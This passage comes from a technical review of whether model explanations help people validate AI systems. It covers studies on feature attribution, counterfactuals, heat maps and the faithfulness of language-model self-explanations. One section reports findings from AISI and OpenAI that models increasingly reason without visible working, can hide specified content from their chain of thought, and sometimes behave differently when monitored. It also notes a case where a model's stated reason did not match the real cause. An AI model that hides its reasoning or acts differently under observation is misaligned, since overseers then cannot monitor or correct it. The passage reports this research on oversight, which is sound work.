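People can also misread an explanation that is entirely accurate. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation for simple models that predicted disease risk. Feature importance ranked the features by how much the model relied on them overall. A decision surface charted how the prediction changed with two features while the others stayed fixed. The other two were a counterfactual and the full model, shown as a formula or a decision tree. About four-fifths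 of the participants had little or no knowledge of machine learning.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one but not the other. For example, a ranking of features by importance does not show whether raising a person's BMI would raise or lower the predicted risk, and a counterfactual that changes glucose and BMI does not show that these are the most important features.

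When an explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 85% of participants were right with the decision surface, 68% with feature importance, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the full model. When it did not, only 39% recognised that they could not infer the answer with the counterfactual, and significantly fewer did with each of the other three. Participants rated feature importance and decision surfaces as the easiest to understand, and Xuan and colleagues conclude that easily understood explanations are the most likely to mislead.

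The evidence for that general rule is weaker than the title suggests. People found the full model hard to understand, yet they over-interpreted it about as often as feature importance or the decision surface. Some of the advantage of counterfactuals may come from confusion, because someone who can't follow an explanation may answer "cannot infer" to both statements, which is wrong for one and right for the other. The statements also differed in how plausible they seemed. Most people already believe that a higher BMI raises the risk of diabetes, so they could agree with that statement without consulting the chart.

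The misreadings are still a problem for validation. With feature importance and the full model, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were significantly more confident than those who recognised that they could not draw a conclusion. Every explanation in the study described its model faithfully, so repeating the explanation, randomising the model's weights or running a deletion test would not have prevented the mistake.

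## Explanations of language models tested on changed prompts

Unlike a credit model or an image classifier, a language model can write an explanation of its own answer. The explanation may come before the answer, as step-by-step reasoning (often called a chain of thought), or after it, as a justification. LIME and SHAP compute attributions from a model's behaviour, but a self-explanation is more text from the same model. It can be fluent and sensible and still misstate what the answer depended on.

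A reviewer can test a model's explanation of its own answer by changing the prompt and running the model again. If a model recommends refusing a loan and gives the applicant's debts as the reason, the reviewer can remove the debts from the prompt and see whether the recommendation changes.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same prompt can produce different answers and explanations on different runs. If a model recommends refusal in 60% of runs and approval in the rest, two runs on the same prompt will disagree 48% of the time. Comparing one run before an edit with one run after it therefore reveals very little about the edit's effect. Asking for an explanation can also make a model's answers worse, so a reviewer should test with the prompt that the live system will use.

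### Predicting the answers to follow-up questions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this kind of test into a measurement of simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The protocol has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes follow-up questions that the explanation seems to settle.
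3. People read the explanation and work out what the model should answer to each follow-up. They discard any follow-up for which the explanation implies no answer.
4. The researchers put the remaining follow-ups to the model and compare its answers with the predictions.

The share of correct predictions is the explanation's precision:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf{1}\bigl[h(x')=o_{x'}\bigr]$$

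*C*\* is the set of follow-ups that remain after step 3, *h*(*x′*) is the reader's prediction for follow-up *x′*, and *o* is the model's actual answer. The bold 1 equals one when the prediction matches the answer and zero otherwise.

In one example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find. On yes/no general-knowledge questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision (0.02 or less).

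The study did not test how well people predicted the models' answers without an explanation. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so someone who always predicted the correct answer might have scored nearly as well.

### Large gains for model judges, small ones for people

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, published in January, added a comparison without explanations and also varied the follow-up questions. Language models wrote three of their seven sets. The other four altered the original question in a set way:

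- replacing the key term with a related one ("Could a cheetah outrun a car?" became a question about a sports car)
- changing the quantity ("Do all birds fly?" became "Do some birds fly?")
- adding background facts to the question
- changing an assumption, for instance by supposing that France had a president instead of a king.

Two language models acting as judges made most of the predictions. On average, explanations raised the accuracy of the weaker judge, GPT-3.5, by about 30 percentage points and that of the stronger judge, GPT-4.1, by about 15. According to Hong and Roth, the stronger judge gained less because it already predicted fairly well without explanations.

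The scoring also increased the weaker judge's measured gain, because judges could decline to guess and a declined question counted as wrong. In one condition, where this judge predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-ups that GPT-4 had written, step-by-step explanations raised its overall accuracy from 48% to 81%. The share of questions it attempted rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy on those questions rose only from 84% to 88%. About 29 of the 33 points therefore came from attempting more questions.

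The 28 volunteers, all students, predicted GPT-4's answers first without explanations and then with them, and had to guess every time. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 14 more correct predictions in 700 and could be due to chance or practice. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant correctly predicted an answer about police officers, then changed the prediction after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The comparison was persuasive but had no bearing on what GPT-4 would answer.

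Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both people and model judges anticipate a model's behaviour. The evidence for people is weak and mainly shows a rise in confidence. The model judges were also poor substitutes for people, matching their yes/no predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

The judges often predicted that a model would repeat its original answer, but explanations did reduce this bias. When GPT-4's original answer was wrong and a language model had written the follow-up, explanations lowered the rate of such predictions by 20 to 30 points.

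### Attributions put into words

In June, Hong and Roth tested attributions and self-explanations in the same way. Three small open models answered 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair consisting of a question about a Wikipedia passage and a follow-up about the same passage. An attribution method identified the sentences or words that had most affected the first answer, and a template turned them into statements such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". GPT-5-mini then predicted the model's answer to the follow-up. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to GPT-5-mini's accuracy.

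| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Top sentence and its top words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Adding the top words to the top sentence made the explanation less useful than the sentence alone. Rewriting the attribution as fluent prose removed most of the benefit. Hong and Roth take this as evidence that fluency is not the same as usefulness. The rewriter had to produce a single concise sentence, so it may also have cut details that the judge needed.

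Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of what it provided was information about the passage. When Hong and Roth gave the judge Llama's reasoning and asked it to predict the other models' answers, the average gain was still 18.2 points, about three-quarters of the gain in predicting Llama's own answers. In one case, the reasoning included the point that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine. This makes it easy to predict how any model will answer a follow-up question about when the office was founded, but a reviewer who read the passage carefully could have made the same prediction.

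The predictor was again a language model, and the January results give reason to doubt that people would gain as much. The two studies' results also differed on the value of reasoning written before the answer. In the January study, it was no more useful to the judges than a justification written afterwards. The later task required models to find facts in a passage and recognise when a fact was missing, and written reasoning may reveal more about how a model does that than about how it answers a yes/no question of general knowledge.

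### A more favourable result

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the tasks asked for a yes/no judgement about a person described by a few features, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. For the altered prompt, the team used another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, which avoided implausible descriptions. They collected 7,000 such pairs, and five language models predicted the tested models' answers with and without seeing their explanations.

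Explanations from every one of the 18 models improved the predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also report the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If predictors' accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, they have gained 6 of a possible 20 points, and the score is 30%. The models scored between 11% and 37%. Even a perfect explanation could not reach 100%, because some models gave inconsistent answers. For Qwen3-32B, which scored 36%, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 78%.

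The averages include some bad failures. For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors got the altered case wrong. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the team swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The score fell slightly, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. They see this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The drop is statistically clear, but roughly nine-tenths of the benefit came from a plausible account of the case, which another model could write equally well.

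### Unusual behaviour in open-ended use

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) reports a much harder test. The system collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them taken from real conversations. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour and tests possible causes by making 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and collecting new responses after each one.

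In one case, a short piece of code contained a function called randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min". Despite the names, the function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so inputs of 10 and 2 produce numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B usually described the range as 2 to 9.

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% |
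| Inputs renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Inputs renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Function shown without the surrounding code | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the inputs do | 73% |

The names were evidently the main cause. The other edits matter as much as the successful one, because they rule out the surrounding code as the cause and show that an explicit comment does not reliably fix the problem. A reviewer who had tried only the comment might have concluded that Gemma could not follow the arithmetic.

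Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test explanations. A predictor read the conversation and a proposed edit, then judged whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. Edits that changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points counted as having an effect, and those that changed it by at most 15 counted as having none. The team excluded edits that fell between these thresholds.

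The researchers tested five predictors, from the small Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The predictors did no better with the models' ordinary self-explanations than with the conversation alone. The researchers then used the findings of tens of thousands of investigations to train two models to explain their own behaviour. These explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest less accurate, because they confidently claimed that specific edits would change the behaviour, and those claims were often wrong.

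In a separate test, users described a personal conflict and added their own opinion about who was to blame. The smaller trained model, Qwen3-8B, attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and in 82% of the cases where it had not. It had learned to cite a plausible cause, but not to distinguish the cases where that cause applied.

Tools that read a model's internal activity did no better. Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 three such tools, and its AUC was 0.808 to 0.812 with a tool and 0.814 without one.

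### Where the disagreement lies

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. In the heart disease data, a prompt contains fewer than a dozen features, all obviously relevant, and an explanation that names the important ones helps predict what happens when one changes. In an open-ended conversation, any word could be the cause of the model's behaviour. The investigators also chose behaviour because it was unexpected, so they studied the cases in which a sensible-sounding explanation was least likely to be right, whereas Mayne and colleagues averaged over ordinary cases.

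The predictors differed too, and Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were not the strongest models available. A strong predictor can infer much of what an explanation contains without being given it, which would also explain why Hong and Roth's weaker judge gained more than the stronger one.

The two results are therefore compatible. Self-explanations carry some information about routine decisions on structured cases, but they are a poor guide to why a model did something strange, which is when a reviewer is most likely to want an explanation. Neither study tested people, and the only human evidence here is Hong and Roth's small gain.

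A reviewer should therefore use a self-explanation, like an attribution, to suggest possible causes, and then test them by editing the prompt. A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues costs about $1 to $2 in model usage, so cost is seldom a reason to rely on the explanation alone. Explanations matter more when no edit can cleanly isolate the cause, for example when a model may have behaved well because it recognised a test.

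### Adding demographic details to a medical question

Reviewers can use the same method to look for bias. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) began each of 150 US medical licensing exam questions with an added sentence describing the patient as male or female and as white, Black or Hispanic. They then compared six models' answers to these versions with the same models' answers to the original questions. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

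We cannot tell from this experiment how many of the changes were due to race or sex. The added sentence gave the patient's age as 45 unless the code found an age in the question's opening, and it sometimes contradicted the case. One prompt introduced a 45-year-old white male and then described a 25-year-old woman with double vision. The models also ran with a setting that makes their answers vary, and the team did not report the natural baseline, which is how often an answer changed when they repeated the original question without any addition. If that rate were 18%, the demographic details would explain almost none of the changes.

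The overall rate of 20.3% is also hard to reconcile with the rates reported for individual models, which run from 16.0% for MedGemma to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM and average 36%. Each model contributed the same number of comparisons, so the average should equal the overall rate. The two sets of figures therefore can't be measuring the same thing.

A better version of this study would change only the demographic words already in a case, run each version many times and include repeats of the unaltered case. Clinicians would then judge whether any remaining difference was justified, since a patient's sex can properly affect a diagnosis. No clinicians took part in this study, and language models judged stereotypes in the explanations.

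In the second half of the study, the models had to produce their own counterfactual explanations. Each model had to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different target answer correct, and then answer the altered question. In a successful example, MedGemma doubled a patient's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose of a blood thinner. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. In more than half of the failures, the change was plausible but the model did not give the target answer.

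Accuracy was a poor guide to whether a model could produce valid counterfactuals. A version of DeepSeek R1 answered 82% of the questions correctly but produced a valid counterfactual for only 10%. The task was sometimes unreasonable, because the target was the first answer option that differed from the model's own, even if no small change could lead to it. The low success rate is still a good reason to test any counterfactual a language model proposes by running the model on it before believing it.

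### Looking for mistakes in written reasoning

Besides using a model's reasoning to predict its behavior, reviewers read it to check whether the answer follows. The reasoning can help with this check even if it does not reflect how the model reached the answer, because reviewers can still find errors in it, such as a faulty step in a calculation.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people to judge reasoning in six formats, including a bare answer, ordinary step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a problem broken down into smaller ones. GPT-5 wrote the reasoning for arithmetic, factual and logic problems. To keep answer quality from affecting the comparison, the team used only 27 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format. They then planted one error, either a miscalculation or a false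 premise, in each of 42 pieces of reasoning, so they knew what participants should find.

People preferred the formats with plans and smaller problems, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With their preferred formats, they raised more false alarms about correct reasoning and reported high trust and little willingness to check. It would therefore be a mistake for a team to choose a display for its reviewers simply by asking which one they like.

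Planted errors make the scoring objective, but they may be easier or harder to spot than the errors a model makes on its own. Only about a fifth of the candidate problems passed the team's filter, and those were probably easier than the problems reviewers most need help with. For the factual questions, only two of the six formats contained planted errors, so the evidence there is more limited than for arithmetic and logic.

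### Hard problems solved without visible reasoning

Checking reasoning in this way works only if the written reasoning contains the steps that mattered. When a model cannot solve a problem without writing out its working, at least part of the solution has to appear in the text, but recent models need to write out their working less and less. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, reports that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

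*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives the main figures from AISI's tests. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI instructed them to, although they struggled to keep doing this over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without being instructed to.

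OpenAI's research suggests the same. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text) and some changes in model design to a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down. The OpenAI team calls its measures imperfect but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

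For a reviewer, a factor's absence from a model's reasoning is weak evidence that the factor had no effect. Unmentioned factors can affect even small models on trivial tasks. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and in its reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the team moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen3-8B chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

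Reviewers can test whether moving an item in a list changes a model's answer without seeing the model's reasoning, so such tests will still work on models that write down very little. But someone has to think of moving the item, and written reasoning that omits the real cause of an answer gives no hint of what to change. Reviewers will have to take more of their ideas from domain experts, records of past errors and automated searches. They should also keep the altered prompts as close as possible to ordinary use, because AISI found that models sometimes perform differently when they are being monitored.

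## Reviewing predictions one at a time

Many people who supervise a model review its outputs one at a time and never audit the model itself. A clinician, loan officer or content moderator has to accept or overrule each output, often with little time and no way to edit the input and run the model again. An explanation is useful to them if it helps them tell right outputs from wrong ones.

### What counts as a gain

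Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and overrule an output that is right. When a decision has two possible answers, the reviewer's accuracy depends on both:

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a_R+(1-p)(1-a_W)$$

Here *p* is the share of the model's outputs that are right, *a_R* is the share of right outputs that the reviewer accepts, and *a_W* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts.

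Suppose an explanation makes a reviewer 10 percentage points more likely to accept any output, right or wrong:

| | Accepts right outputs | Accepts wrong outputs | Accuracy if the model is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if the model is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 80% | 50% | 74% | 65% |
| Output and explanation | 90% | 60% | 80% | 65% |

The reviewer catches fewer errors with the explanation than without it. Accuracy still rises by 6 points with the better model, because that model is usually right and the reviewer now agrees with it more often. Accuracy alone would make this look like a success, so it is useful to ask for separate acceptance rates for correct and incorrect predictions.

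People who see a model's output with an explanation often do better than people who work alone, but the output by itself may account for the whole gain. To measure what the explanation adds, an experiment needs an AI-only control, in which reviewers see the output without any explanation.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study that tested a model's predictions both with and without explanations. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with the model's prediction, and then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad saliency map. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both. The last 0.8 points were not statistically significant, and practice could account for them because the maps always came last. Without the prediction-only condition, the full 6-point gain could have been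 mistaken for evidence that explanations help.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a bad model, in a randomised trial published in *JAMA*. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read real cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

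Each clinician judged two cases without a model and six with a model's ratings. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map on the chest X-ray. The ratings came from a standard model in three of the six cases and, in the other three, from a model that the team had deliberately biased, for example to give a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the clinicians' baseline of 73.0%.

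| | Ratings only | Ratings and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, with a 95% confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 to a recovery of 7.2. They could have recovered more than half the loss, but their effect could also be zero, so they can't be counted on as a safeguard. Even with the maps, clinicians did much worse than they had without any model. For the standard model, the extra 1.5 points may not be real either, because the confidence intervals for the two gains overlap heavily.

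The maps did contain a clue, because when a biased model responded to old age, they highlighted areas of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. To use this clue, clinicians had to realise that the model was reading the patient's age from the bones, and then discount its rating. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Each clinician also saw only three biased outputs. A validator who saw the bones highlighted in 30 X-rays of elderly patients would probably have a better chance of suspecting that the model was using age, and could then test that directly.

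### Heat maps and similar examples

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared heat maps with a much simpler aid. They asked 320 laypeople whether an image classifier's label for a photograph was right. Everyone saw the label and the model's confidence in it. The AI-only group saw nothing else, and each of the other groups saw one of the following:

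- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label
- a map of the photograph's most prominent object, produced without any reference to the classifier
- the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

About half the participants judged general images, many of them of everyday objects, and the rest judged dog breeds. Each answered 30 scored questions.

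| Shown with the label and confidence | General images | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On the general images, similar photographs were significantly better than Grad-CAM and the prominent-object map. In one case, the classifier mislabeled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. Photographs of real lorikeets, with their blue and orange plumage, make the mistake obvious, while a heat map only highlights the bird.

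On the dog images, people were significantly less accurate with either similar photographs or extremal perturbation than with only the label and confidence. The classifier's wrong label was often a breed almost identical to the right one, so the photographs seemed to confirm it. The bird-watchers in Spitzer and colleagues' study had the same trouble when a wrong answer came with three matching photographs.

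The classifier had mislabelled two-thirds of the images in the test pool, half of them because the team had altered the pixels to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any of the dog groups. People accepted too many wrong labels regardless of what they were shown.

The maps seem to help more under ordinary conditions. Nguyen and colleagues also analyzed the results without the altered images, weighting the rest by how often each type occurs in practice. People judging general images then scored 84.8% with the confidence score alone and up to 88.8% with a heat map. But they did better with all three kinds of map than with the confidence score alone, including the prominent-object map, which took no account of the classifier. At least part of the gain therefore can't have come from learning what the classifier responded to. Such maps may simply direct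 people's attention to the object, and people who saw the prominent-object map also tended to reject more labels.

A smaller test used 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw similar photographs averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps averaged 68.0%. Eleven people are too few to establish which aid is better, and none of them worked from the model's confidence alone.

Developers could not have predicted these results from the usual automatic scores. Nguyen and colleagues checked whether three common measures of how well a heat map covers the object in an image correlated with how often people judged the image correctly. The highest correlation was 0.22, and most were close to zero.

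### Highlighted words

Attributions for text usually appear as highlighted words. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, asked people to predict whether others would consider a social media post toxic, with advice from an unreliable model. Highlighting had no significant effect on their accuracy or on how often they agreed with the model, but it changed the kinds of mistakes they made and made the task less demanding. For a moderator reviewing hundreds of posts, the reduced effort could justify keeping the highlighting, provided the new mistakes are no worse than the old ones.

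In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) studied what happens when the highlighted words suggest discrimination. They asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, eight right and six wrong. All six errors fitted gender stereotypes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

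The team had trained two models that agreed on all 14 biographies. One used words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict gender, including pronouns and "husband". A third of the participants saw the first model's words highlighted, a third saw the second model's, and the rest saw only the recommendations.

| | No highlighting | Job-related words | Gendered words |
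|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Average fairness rating, out of 5 | Not asked | 3.5 | 2.5 |

In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga found that people who saw gendered words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the model than people who saw job-related words. Both models made exactly the same mistakes, though only one looked fair. The first group overruled right and wrong recommendations alike, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Accepting every recommendation would have given an accuracy of 57%.

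The explanations changed how errors were split between women and men. Without highlighting, people wrongly labelled 41.3% of women professors as teachers, compared with 21.9% of men professors. Highlighting gendered words cut this gap from about 19 points to 9.7, while highlighting job-related words widened it.

The smaller gap seen with explanations that reveal the use of gender is not evidence of better judgement. A person who ignored the biographies and tossed a coin for each one would, on average, have closed the gap completely, with an accuracy of 50%. Schoeffer and colleagues similarly attribute the change to a shift in the types of errors rather than an ability to spot them. An organisation might still want that shift if it already knows that its model's errors follow a stereotype, but then it could correct the model.

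### Counterfactuals and a more sceptical reviewer

An attribution may encourage a reviewer to agree with an output, while a counterfactual makes them consider how the output could have been different. Lee and Chew (2023) therefore expected counterfactuals to reduce overreliance, and tested this with seven therapists and ten laypeople in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*.

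Participants watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth and rated the quality of the movement. They gave a first rating alone and a final one after seeing a model's rating with an explanation. In one condition, the explanation was a chart of the three features with the highest SHAP scores, and in the other it was the same chart plus a written counterfactual from DiCE. Every participant used both displays, with eight cases for each, and the model was wrong in five of the eight.

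Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21%. That figure is the net gain in right decisions of every kind, 29 out of 136 decisions. The result is less favourable when the model's right and wrong outputs are counted separately. The table shows how many more outputs people rejected when they had the counterfactuals.

| | Wrong outputs | Right outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 more of 35 (31 points) | 6 more of 21 (29 points) |
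| Laypeople | 28 more of 50 (56 points) | 4 more of 30 (13 points) |

The laypeople became better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The therapists mostly became more sceptical of all outputs, which helped only because the model was usually wrong. If both groups together responded in the same way to a model that was right in 80 of 100 cases, they would reject about 9 more of its wrong outputs and about 16 more of its right ones, and would be less accurate overall. This calculation is hypothetical, since people might well trust a better model more. But the model in the experiment did much better in ordinary testing than on the cases chosen for the participants, so its real users would mostly see right outputs.

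Even with counterfactuals, both groups' final ratings of the cases the model got wrong were worse than their ratings before seeing its answer, although the drop was smaller than with the chart alone. The experiment had no AI-only control, so we can't tell whether either display was better than showing the model's rating alone.

Participants took longer with counterfactuals, 75 seconds per case compared with 57, and found them more frustrating. Average trust was 45 out of 100 with counterfactuals and 74 without. Lee and Chew consider the lower figure better calibrated because the model was right in only 37.5% of the cases. They may be right, but a confusing display could also lower people's trust in a good model.

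Counterfactuals do not always make people more sceptical. In the house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues, interval counterfactuals increased reliance on the model, except when participants could not see some of the house's key features.

### The average over many trials

Results vary so much between single trials that a pooled estimate is more informative. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. All the experiments measured how often people chose correctly from a fixed set of answers.

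The experiments used different tasks, so Haag converted each result to a standardised mean difference:

$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{with explanation}}-\bar{x}_{\text{comparison}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the gap between the two groups' average scores, and *s* is the typical spread of individual scores within the groups. In the experiment with biographies, *s* was about 13 to 14 percentage points, so a difference of 0.1 would have meant slightly more than one extra correct decision in 100.

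People who had a model's output and an explanation did better than people working alone by 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), which would be about 7 percentage points on the biographies. They did better than people who saw only the output by 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), or about 1.2 points. Most of the benefit evidently comes from the output, but the two comparisons draw on partly different experiments, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give an exact effect for the output alone.

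Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, checking for problems such as poorly documented random assignment or the exclusion of many participants from the analysis.

| Risk of bias | Experiments | Gain over the output alone |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 12 | 0.11 |
| High | 4 | 0.28 |

The differences between these groups were statistically significant. Leaving out the high-risk experiments lowers the overall gain to 0.07, with an interval that just includes zero. Haag's standard was not especially strict, since an experiment could count as low-risk without a preregistered plan.

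Five outlying results out of 68 accounted for most of the variation between experiments. Without them, the gain was 0.10. Haag describes the effect of explanations as highly dependent on context, and these figures don't prove that context is unimportant, since removing outliers always makes results look more alike. But they suggest that a team choosing an explanation for its reviewers should expect a small effect unless it has specific evidence of a larger one.

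Haag then compared the types of explanation, again using the output alone as the baseline:

| Explanation | Gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only attribution had a significant effect, but this does not show that it works better than counterfactuals. The three types did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.49), and the wide interval for counterfactuals contains the whole interval for attribution. Haag's counterfactual group also includes anchors.

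These averages apply to a narrow task. Haag excluded experiments in which people predicted a model's output, so the analysis does not measure simulatability. Haag also excluded experiments that showed explanations only after a decision, to help with later ones, so the analysis does not measure what people learn from explanations over time. It also leaves out estimates on a continuous scale, such as prices, and designs in which the same people try several displays, as in Lee and Chew's experiment. Because the meta-analysis measures accuracy, it does not count saved effort, which was the main benefit that Carton and colleagues found.

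For validation, the most important omission is whether explanations help people detect flawed models. A heat map that highlights a hospital tag may not help with a single diagnosis, but it could lead a validator to test the tag's effect on the model and withhold the model from use. The effect of 0.09 on single decisions therefore does not measure how useful explanations are in an audit. The results also do not show how clinicians or loan officers would respond after months with the same system, when they might have learned its weaknesses or stopped reading the explanations.

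### Advice that makes a decision worse

An average effect near zero could mean that people ignore explanations, or that explanations improve some decisions and worsen others. To separate these possibilities, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (*Unveiling the hidden layer*, 2026) asked 200 participants to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, both before and after seeing a model's answer. About half also saw SHAP values. The team had manipulated some of the model's inputs so that it was right only half the time, and participants received no feedback on their results.

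A harmful switch meant changing a right judgement to the model's wrong answer, and a helpful switch meant changing a wrong judgement to the model's right answer. Participants averaged 1.0 harmful and 0.6 helpful switches over the 12 cars, so on balance the advice made their decisions worse.

Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations help people scrutinise advice, which reduces harmful switches, but also give them reasons not to scrutinise it, which increases them. People who saw SHAP values rated the model as more transparent. Those who rated it as more transparent also tended to consider it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. Among people with similar views of the model's competence and responsibility, however, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches.

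The theory is plausible, and the shift in responsibility is a particular concern where a human is legally accountable for the decision. But the evidence that the explanations themselves cause harm is weak. The correlation between seeing SHAP values and making harmful switches was only 0.105, or about 0.3 extra harmful switches per person over the 12 cars. With 200 participants, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

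The rest of the argument relies on a questionnaire that participants filled in after the task. The team randomly assigned the explanations, but not how transparent or competent participants thought the model was, or how responsible they held it. Someone might have rated the model as competent because they had just followed its advice several times.

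## Arranging the review so that explanations help

If explanations add as little to single decisions as Haag's average suggests, how a manager organises the review may matter more than the type of explanation. The manager decides whether reviewers learn the right answers, how much work a check takes, whether reviewers form their own view first, and what they know about the model's flaws.

### Finding out the right answer

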